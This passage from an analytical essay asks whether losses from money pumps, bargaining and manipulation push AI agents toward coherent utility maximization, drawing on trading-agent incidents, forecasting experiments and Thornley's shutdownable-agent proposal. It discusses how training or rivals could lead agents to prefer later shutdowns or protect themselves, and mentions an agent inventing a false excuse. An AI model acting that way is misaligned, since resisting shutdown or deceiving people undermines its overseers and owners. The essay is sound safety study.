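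A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer negotiated the price down by $5, while Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers bid it up by $5. The difference in opening prices therefore accounted for $20 of the $30 gap.

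The $20 loss is better described as the agent's own error, because an agent that asks too little will lose money to any buyer who pays the asking price. Only the last part of the gap depended on how the other side behaved. Strategic exploitation in the strict sense requires an agent to predict the other side's strategy and plan around it, and nothing in the results shows that Opus agents did this to Haiku. Anthropic also doesn't describe any lie that produced the price differences, although the agents did sometimes invent details. For example, one agent claimed to have been busy moving house while it was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

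The people with Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. An owner who would have accepted $30 for a ruby and gets $35 thinks the sale went well, because they don't know that another agent would have got $65.

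Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively didn't help either. Agents given this instruction sold items for about $6 more each, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. When buying, they paid no less than other agents.

Since every agent in the real market used Opus, nobody in the experiment lost money by having a weaker agent. The $2.68 and $2.45 are estimates of what people would lose in a market where some have better agents than others. Such a market seems likely, since better models usually cost more.

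In the real market, one agent made an odd purchase unrelated to haggling when it bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and this agent had apparently learned what its owner liked but not what the owner already owned.

### A bot that misread its own wallet

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small gift and sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency instead. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the loss at about $250,000, based on the bot's own statement. The bot's maker, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), gives a higher figure and explains the loss in detail in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

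Pash had given the bot $50,000, a social media account and permission to trade. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The bot began regularly choosing people who begged it for money online, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens, sending the tokens to them and posting a mocking comment.

Then the bot's session could not continue, because the name of one tool call was longer than the model's provider allowed and the provider rejected every request. Pash started a new session and had the bot read its old conversations. The bot still loaded its personality from separate files, and it relearned its habits from the conversations, but it did not pick up that it already owned 52 million tokens.

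The next person asked the bot for 4 units of the currency Solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot bought roughly $300 worth of its tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

How much this cost depends on how one values the tokens:

| Basis | Value |
|---|---|
| The maker's estimate | About $450,000 |
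| The OECD's incident database | $441,000 |
| The bot's own statement | About $250,000 |
| What the recipient reportedly got by selling them | About $40,000 |

The last figure comes from SolanaFloor, a news site, which reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes. Few people were buying, so a large sale would have pushed the price down, and Pash might not have got much more by selling all the tokens at once. The publicity increased trading in the token, which earned the bot fees, and by the end of the day the bot's wallet held over $300,000.

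Pash first suspected prompt injection but ruled it out. The story about the uncle was apparently false, but it accounts for at most the $300 the bot meant to give. The bot would have sent the same 52 million tokens if the story had been true. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) treats the incident as a malfunction in which the bot misinterpreted the request. Pash gives a more precise account, in which the bot understood the request but misread its own balance. A balance check before the purchase, or a cap on the size of any single transfer, would have prevented almost all of the loss.

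### One AI tool in a $6.3 billion theft

Eight months later, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. An AI tool played a part, though apparently a small one. Binance's reconstruction, reported in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), begins in June 2026. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to take over two engineers' computers. On 29 October they used a third engineer's computer to drain the money. The FBI has blamed North Korea.

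On 20 October, the attackers used the AI tool, one of Binance's internal systems, to help reach two more engineers' computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal calls this the only new element. The other steps included a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and none of them needed an AI model.

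The hackers clearly manipulated people, but it is unknown whether they also manipulated the tool. Neither article says that anyone deceived it. Someone who has taken over an engineer's computer may be able to use the engineer's tools in the ordinary way. In that case, the AI system did what an apparently authorized user asked. Tighter limits on what the tool could access might have stopped the attack, but better resistance to planted instructions would not have. Counting the $6.3 billion as an AI agent's loss would be misleading.

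### The robot that raised its own prices

The best example of pure predictability involves an older, much simpler program. In 2007 and 2008, the automated trading firm Timber Hill had a program that offered to buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange throughout the day. Its selling price was slightly higher than its buying price, and the firm earned the difference.

Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently discovered that the program moved both of its prices after every trade, however small. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court (Høyesterett) judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), they bought a large block of shares at the normal price, made several small purchases to push the program's prices up, and then sold everything back to it.

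Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101. It raises both prices by 1 whenever someone buys from it, and lowers both by 1 whenever someone sells to it. A trader could then do the following:

| Trader's move | Price per share | Trader's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 101 | −101,000 |
| Buy 10 | 102 | −1,020 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | −1,030 |
| Buy 10 | 104 | −1,040 |
| Sell 1,000 | 103 | +103,000 |
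| Sell 30 | 102 | +3,060 |
| Total | | +1,970 |

The small purchases cost little but raise the price of the whole block. The real traders also did this in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They chose shares that few other people traded and usually finished within minutes so that nobody would interrupt. One made 243,000 kroner before brokers' fees in 42 such episodes, and the other made 156,442 kroner in 30.

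Of these cases, this one most resembles a money pump. The program accepted each trade and ended up with the same shares and less money. It would have had no reason to accept a single deal to sell 1,030 shares and buy them back for 1,970 kroner more.

The program lost because these two traders had learned its pricing rule and played the best response to it, which is strategic exploitation. Its prices followed the trades, which is reasonable when the people buying think a share is worth more, and it made a profit from ordinary customers. Its preferences were not circular, and its loss was not certain, since the two traders sometimes lost money.

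The case also had an element of manipulation, because the small purchases, though real trades, suggested a demand for the shares that didn't exist. According to the prosecutor's summary in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), all five judges considered the signals misleading. But they acquitted the traders by three votes to two, on the principle that conduct can fit the wording of a criminal law without being wrongful enough to punish. Expert witnesses told the court that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would have understood it and adapted, but the program kept responding in the same way.

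### Which kind is most common?

Many of these episodes have more than one cause, so the table gives the main one.

| Episode | Main cause | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, metal cubes | Agent's error, with some goading | Steepest fall in the shop's value |
| Project Vend, discounts and free items | Manipulation (persuasion) | No total given |
| Project Vend, onion contract | Agents' error | None, because a person stepped in |
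| Project Vend, vote on a name | Manipulation (unsupported claim) | Brief loss of control |
| Newsroom shop | Manipulation | Over $1,000 |
| Project Deal, weaker agents | Bargaining | About $2.50 an item, in simulated sales |
| Project Deal, second snowboard | Agent's error | One snowboard |
| Lobstar Wilde | Agent's error | $40,000 to $450,000 |
| Binance | Manipulation of people; AI tool's part unclear | $6.3 billion |
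| Timber Hill | Strategic exploitation | About 400,000 kroner |

When someone else caused a language-model agent's loss, they usually did it by manipulating the agent. Agents' own errors caused losses about as often, including the largest loss that clearly resulted from an AI agent's decision. None of the losses came from cyclic or incomplete preferences.

Ten episodes are too few to estimate how often each kind of loss occurs, and they are not a representative sample. The three clear cases of agents falling for manipulation all come from Project Vend, where people were trying to trick the agent. Neither of Anthropic's reports on the shop mentions a customer who offered it a circle of swaps, so they give little evidence about whether a money pump would have worked.

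News coverage also favours deception, because a shop that gives its stock to reporters makes a better story than a ruby that sells for $30 too little. Incident databases that rely on news articles have the same bias. Anthropic found the bargaining losses in Project Deal by running the same market four times with different agents, which an ordinary buyer or seller can't do. In simulated markets, agents' habit of accepting the first offer also became clear only across many runs. An office that lost $2.45 on each purchase would lose about $1,000 after some 400 purchases, roughly as much as the newsroom shop lost. Bargaining may therefore cost the owners of AI agents more in total than manipulation does, even though few bargaining losses are reported.

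The Timber Hill case came to light because the Oslo exchange could see every trade and its surveillance system raised automatic alarms. When an office's agent haggles privately with a seller, no third party monitors the deal in this way.

Some victims also have reasons to keep quiet, even about deception. Segal points out that an employee who falls for a fake job interview can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job. Customers of trading platforms may have little to gain from reporting a loss. Finder reviewed the terms of five companies that offer AI trading agents to the public and found that all five make the customer bear the risk of the agent's decisions.

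A money pump should be easier to find than a bad bargain, because the accounts show the same goods going out and coming back while the balance falls. A firm could search its agents' transactions for such loops without knowing the agents' preferences. It would have to check each loop, because some may be legitimate, as when an office pays to swap a monitor for a projector every Friday and back every Monday.

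## Which kind of loss pushes an agent toward maximizing expected utility?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected AI systems to become coherent because incoherence is costly. But a loss makes agents more coherent only if it leads someone to change the agent, or to replace it with a more coherent one. For that to happen, four conditions must hold:

1. The loss happens often enough to matter.
2. Someone or something detects it. This could be the owner, a training process that lowers the agent's score, or a market in which an agent that runs out of money has to stop trading.
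3. The response changes how the agent chooses, or which agents remain in use.
4. Greater coherence is the cheapest remedy.

| Condition | Money pump or Dutch book | Strategic exploitation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens often | No known case in real trade by language-model agents | Probably, in small amounts | Yes, at least where people try it |
| Someone detects it | Easy, from the accounts | Hard, without rerunning the deal | Often |
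| Response changes the agent | Unknown | Yes, in games such as Go | Yes |
| Coherence is the cheapest remedy | Sometimes | No | No |

Money pumps are hard to find even among people. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum post, describes an on-and-off search over a few months that found no clear case, although experiments show that people do have circular preferences.

An agent with a consistent ranking can't fall for a circle of swaps, so money pumps come closest to meeting the fourth condition. But a smaller change may also work. The shopping agent that ranks three monitors in a circle could keep that ranking, remember past offers, and refuse any monitor it ranks below one it has given up. It would pay $3 to swap A for B, then refuse C because it ranks A above C. As Cubitt and Sugden proved, an agent can be safe from money pumps without being consistent. An agent with incoherent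 probabilities can also protect itself, by leaving a gap between its buying and selling prices.

Strategic exploitation pushes an agent to be less predictable and to model its opponent better. When an amateur's trick could beat KataGo, the developers trained the program on the positions it had misjudged, without changing its preferences. In bargaining, avoiding exploitation can even mean turning down the best option available at the time, as with the office that refuses any price above $205.

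Losses to manipulation push an agent toward checking sources and following fixed rules, such as the procedures and payment links that helped Anthropic's shop. Some protective rules, such as ignoring all very unlikely rewards, even make an agent less coherent.

### Three premises about future AI

Bales examines the argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work, will maximize expected utility because it could otherwise be exploited. The argument requires a money pump for every axiom of expected utility theory, a reason to think such AI will avoid money pumps, and a way to use the conclusion to predict behaviour. Bales finds a problem with each of these requirements.

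The first premise fails for continuity, because violating continuity doesn't expose an agent to a true money pump. Bales doubts the reply that capable AI will also refuse to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk. An AI that measures suffering by the number of people who suffer might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to reduce any chance of it. A swindler could not easily profit by promising such a system infinite value in return for £100, because the system would consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere and whether the swindler was lying.

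According to the second premise, capable AI will not be vulnerable to sure losses, because developers will work hard to make AI competent and will keep the systems that do best. But company boards also face strong competition, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Either these cycles seldom cause large losses or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. Greater intelligence may not make an agent's preferences more consistent. Many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate, perhaps because a mind that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

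Bales also argues that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. A would-be exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to use them, and have the right goods to offer. If the agent is immune, the exploiter can still use fraud, threats or better information, which work on coherent agents too. Making an agent immune also takes effort that developers could instead put into teaching it about financial markets, for instance. If the agent distinguishes finely between possible situations, the computation needed to choose consistently across all of them becomes unmanageable.

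A weaker prediction remains, that the risk of exploitation will push AI agents somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a real danger. For current shopping agents, those situations would include comparing prices and delivery times, where tests already find few preference cycles.

The third premise, that the conclusion is informative, fails because, as Rohin Shah argued, any behaviour fits some utility function. To predict what a system will do, we need to know what sort of utility function it has. Bales gives the example of a function that assigns a point for every game of chess won, at any place or time and without limit. A system with this function would plausibly want to survive and gather resources. Another system could be just as coherent and want to win only one game.

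### How competition protects incoherent buyers

Competition can protect irrational agents, although Omohundro expected competitors to punish them. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market, consumers whose preferences change over time never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. But a single dominant seller could exploit the same consumers.

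Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example. A consumer is due to receive 3 units of a good today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the amounts consumed on the three days. The consumer's utility today is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and tomorrow it will be

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Today the consumer cares equally about the second and third days, but on the second day they will care twice as much about that day as about the third. They don't foresee this change. Today they want to divide consumption evenly between those two days, but tomorrow they will want to undo that even split.

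| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A dealer with no rivals can make each offer barely good enough to accept, which leaves the consumer with less on every day and the dealer with about a third of a unit. When dealers compete, they bid their profit down until the consumer can exchange units one for one, and the second trade exactly reverses the first. A consumer who foresees the change of mind is safe even from a single dealer, whose best offer is then the original 3, 2 and 1.

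The consumer loses nothing by changing their mind, so the competitive market puts no pressure on them to become consistent. The market also hides the inconsistency, because at any prices this consumer spends half their wealth on the first day, a third on the second and a sixth on the third, exactly like someone who always maximizes 3 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃. So the rarity of money pumps doesn't show that agents are coherent.

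The theorem assumes that preferences are time-separable, so that the value of consuming something today doesn't depend on what one consumes tomorrow. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, offer the alternative condition that some unchanging utility function would lead to the same purchases, as in the example. The theorem also doesn't directly cover an agent that ranks three monitors in a circle at one moment, since Laibson's consumer has a consistent ranking on each day. Competition should still help that agent, because rival dealers would drive the $3 fee down toward the cost of making the swap.

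Trading costs weaken the protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if agents misjudge their own future behaviour. An AI agent could reduce this danger by learning to predict its own later choices, without changing its preferences.

Competition also doesn't prevent some other losses. If the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, trading at competitive prices again leads to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse according to the consumer's preferences on each of the three days. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything. Laibson also imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life. In a competitive market this mistake is harmless, because apples cost the same for everyone. But if the person thinks that only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge a very high price.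 A seller who lies about its own product is trying to create this second kind of mistake.

Competing sellers don't always have a reason to correct a buyer's mistakes either. Suppose it costs $100 to supply a printer, and sellers make another $90 from overpriced ink if the buyer's agent doesn't think about ink beforehand. Half of agents don't, and the other half get their ink elsewhere, at a cost of $10 in extra effort. Competition then pushes the price of the printer down to 100 − ½ × 90 = $55. The total cost is $145 for the careless agents and $65 for the careful ones, including the effort. An honest seller could charge $100 for the printer, sell ink at cost and explain the trick to everyone. But an agent that understood the explanation would buy the $55 printer and get its ink elsewhere. Because of this "curse of education", as Laibson calls it, an agent's owner can't rely on the market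 to reveal such losses.

### Would the agent want to change?

An AI system that could redesign itself might not need anyone else to correct it. But it would need a reason to become more coherent, and the researcher Katja Grace has questioned whether an incoherent agent has one.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a cable and $1, and also between a cable and $2. It is willing to trade $2 for a cable and then the cable for $1, ending up a dollar poorer without regarding either trade as a loss. By repeating these trades in either direction, it can reach any sum of money without making a trade it objects to. With these preferences, it can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. The circular swaps raise the same difficulty, since the agent welcomed each of them.

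Grace notes that people who are slightly inconsistent don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more consistent over time. This may be because some of their preferences are much firmer than others. An agent that firmly prefers more money to less has a reason to stop the swaps, but that reason doesn't determine which preference in the circle it should give up.

Giving up a preference can also look like a mistake to the agent itself. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training its successor. A coherent successor must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C instead, it will sometimes pay to get A rather than C, and the first AI, which prefers C, would expect it to pay for something worse. Keeping a record of past trades avoids this problem because it stops the repeated losses without changing the preferences.

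The owner doesn't face this puzzle, because they can judge the agent by the money left in its account. Owners and developers are therefore more likely to push the agent toward coherence than its own reflection is, and they will favour coherence in the things they measure.

### Waste without an adversary

None of these objections applies to the best argument for coherence pressure, because that argument doesn't assume a trader. An incoherent agent wastes resources even when everyone around it is honest.

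Suppose the architecture office's agent pays $50 for a printer installation that saves the staff an hour, and on the same day declines to pay $10 for a monitor installation that would also save an hour. Had it made the opposite choices, the office would still have saved an hour and would have $40 more. The agent lost money because it valued an hour differently in the two purchases, not because a seller took advantage of it.

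This kind of waste can meet all four conditions. It can happen whenever an agent makes more than one trade-off between time and money, and a training process that scores the agent on the office's total time and money will detect it and adjust the agent. The obvious remedy is to value an hour at the same price throughout, say $30. Fixed exchange rates like this are much of what a utility function provides. Bales grants in a footnote that ordinary events can lead an agent into a damaging series of choices without an exploiter, but thinks this justifies immunity only to the losses likely to arise that way. However, a capable system will face many trade-offs, so the immunity might have to be broad.

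The argument for coherent beliefs is even cleaner. Dragonevskiy extends a known theorem about the Brier score, which measures a forecast's error by squaring the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Let q be a list of stated probabilities that is not coherent, π(q) the closest coherent list, and w the outcome. Then, whatever the outcome,

‖π(q) − w‖² ≤ ‖q − w‖² − ‖q − π(q)‖²

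where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared gaps. Making the list coherent therefore always reduces the error. Take the agent that gives rain a probability of 30% and no rain 60%. The closest coherent forecasts are 35% and 65%.

| | Error with 30% and 60% | Error with 35% and 65% |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 |
| It doesn't rain | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 |

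So a developer who rewards accurate forecasts gives the agent some reward for coherence too, even if no one ever bets against it.

But the guaranteed gain in accuracy is small. It equals the squared size of the correction, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's stock market test, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.002 on sets of 14 forecasts. For a set with that profit, the guaranteed gain is at most 14 × 0.002² = 0.000056. Halving every contradiction halves the profit a bettor can make but cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter. Training for accuracy should therefore remove large contradictions but do little about small ones, which only someone betting against the agent would have much reason to look for.

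### Does training for accuracy make models coherent?

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) provides a test of the waste argument, because the training didn't reward consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to forecast using about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister by a certain date. For each question, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. The reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score.

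They then ran ten kinds of consistency check on the model before and after training, using questions about events up to 2028. The figures below measure the guaranteed gain an outsider could make from the model's contradictions.

| Check | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event against its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
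| Two wordings of one question | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| "A or B" against A and B separately | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| An event against its opposite | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives a larger overall improvement, 44%, which doesn't match these detailed results. A second measure of inconsistency fell by only 4%.

This is modest support for the waste argument. Training for accuracy made the model more coherent in most respects, but worse at the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. This is possibly because nearly all the training questions were open-ended and only about 2,000 were yes-or-no, so the model had little practice at judging whether something would fail to happen. The results also come from one model, and changes of this size could differ between training runs.

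Making a model's forecasts coherent does not seem to improve their accuracy much. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove arbitrage. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system targeted, especially for an event and its opposite. But they did not become reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system did not compute the closest coherent forecasts exactly. But it suggests that any gains in accuracy are too small to matter much to a developer who only wants better forecasts.

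Dragonevskiy's experiments show even more clearly how narrow the effect can be. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to answer yes-or-no questions about facts. In training, Dragonevskiy also scored some versions for accuracy on the statements and negations used in the consistency tests, and penalized some of those by the profit a trader could make from their contradictions. The figures are guaranteed profits per unit staked.

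| Training | A claim against its negation | One claim in two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts, with accuracy scored on the test-type statements | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| The same, with the trader penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on facts raised the model's accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83% but did not make it more coherent. Scoring negations for accuracy made its answers more consistent across negations, but not across question formats. Only the trader penalty reduced both kinds of inconsistency. For this model, at least, becoming more competent was not enough to produce coherence, and a simulated adversary did much more to improve it.

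### Training for coherence on purpose

The trader in that experiment was a program the developer added, and no money changed hands. Developers can therefore create coherence pressure even if no one exploits their systems in real life.

A model can also become coherent without being accurate. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, which had the trader penalty but no accuracy score on the statements the trader bet on, two of the four runs became coherent but less accurate. A model can avoid the penalty by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with each other but not with the facts. Adding the accuracy score mostly solved this without making the model's answers worse, and eight of ten runs met the stability standard set in advance. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, one run in four still lost much of its accuracy on facts.

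Andrews proposes similar penalties for a wider range of behaviour. One uses de Finetti's theorem to penalize incoherent probabilities. Another penalizes contradictory purchases under different budgets, and a third penalizes investment choices that no single combination of probabilities and utility function can explain. A developer can compute all three from the model's answers to invented problems, without knowing the right answers. Reducing the penalties to zero would make the tested choices consistent with maximizing expected utility (or just utility, for the purchases), but it wouldn't determine which utility function they fit. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test and still have terrible goals.

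Training can also give a model a particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model to choose investments with a set degree of risk aversion. They did this for two degrees, and in both cases recovered the intended preference from the model's choices among investments it had not seen in training.

Some developers may impose coherence without meaning to. A common way to train language models is to collect judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a "reward model" that gives every answer a score, and train the language model to score highly. Scores always form a ranking, so if the judges' preferences are circular, the reward model has to override at least one of them. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out that such cycles are common when the judges are themselves language models, and proposes a training method that doesn't need a single ranking. Without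 such a method, ordinary training will push models toward a ranking even where the judges have none.

### Would traders wear away an AI's acceptance of shutdown?

Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI that accepts shutdown depends on the AI lacking some preferences, so anything that fills them in could make the AI unsafe. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. For example, an agent might prefer earning $20 before a Friday shutdown to earning $10 before a Friday shutdown, but have no preference between either and earning $15 before a Monday shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It could therefore be as good at shopping as any other agent, and *Towards shutdownable agents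 via stochastic choice* argues that it would plausibly still use no resources to resist shutdown.

A trader could try to profit from the gap. Suppose an agent will shut down on Friday and has $10 to spend. The company that hosts it offers to postpone the shutdown to Monday, and the agent accepts because it has no preference between the two days. The company then offers to move the shutdown back to Friday for $1, and the agent accepts again. It now has its original shutdown time but $1 less.

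This scheme is unlikely to create much pressure to change the agent's design. A monitor dealer can't run it, because only someone who can change when the agent shuts down can make these offers. The agent may also refuse at either step. If the trick became common, developers could add Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. The agent would then refuse to pay the dollar and would keep the gap in its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this reply by proving that agents can have such gaps and still avoid sure losses. Bales, however, suspects that some money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI behaves, but leaves the question open.

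Rivals could do more damage by shutting the agent down. If a competing bidder can crash the office's agent during an auction, the agent will not spend even $1 of the office's money to prevent it. The crash is no loss by the agent's own preferences, but the office loses the auction. Owners who suffer such attacks may ask for agents that protect themselves, which the design is meant to avoid. The office could instead pay for secure servers and leave the agent's preferences alone, but it would have to know why leaving them alone matters.

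*Why Not Subagents?* describes a different threat, which comes from inside the agent. It argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. Suppose an agent has a monitor and no preference between monitors and chairs. It might later get the chance to swap the monitor for a chair, and then the chair for the same monitor plus $10 of store credit. If it always turns down swaps between things it can't compare, it will miss the credit. If it commits beforehand to accept both swaps, it will get the credit, and from then on it will behave as if it preferred the chair to the monitor alone, and the monitor with the credit to the chair.

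A defender of the design can reply that the agent needs no such commitment. If it foresees that the chair leads to the better monitor, it can accept the first swap for that reason and still choose freely between chairs and monitors on other occasions. This works when the agent knows which offers are coming. When it doesn't, a commitment may bring gains, so the agent could have a reason to make one even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

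Training is probably the most serious danger to the gap. A system that shuts down early usually gets less done, so if developers reward it for finished work, it may learn to prefer later shutdowns. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by reducing the agent's reward for a practice run if it has often chosen the same length earlier in the series. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and pursuing its goal as well as it can within each run.

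Later training could close this gap in the agent's preferences. A reward model that scores long runs above short ones would teach the agent to prefer long runs. A general penalty for incoherence might also close the gap, because no single utility function fits the agent's choices. An agent with the gap chooses at random between a Friday and a Monday shutdown, even after someone adds a dollar to one of them. Developers who want to keep the gap would have to exclude choices about shutdown from any such penalty and repeat the test with the extra dollar after each round of training.
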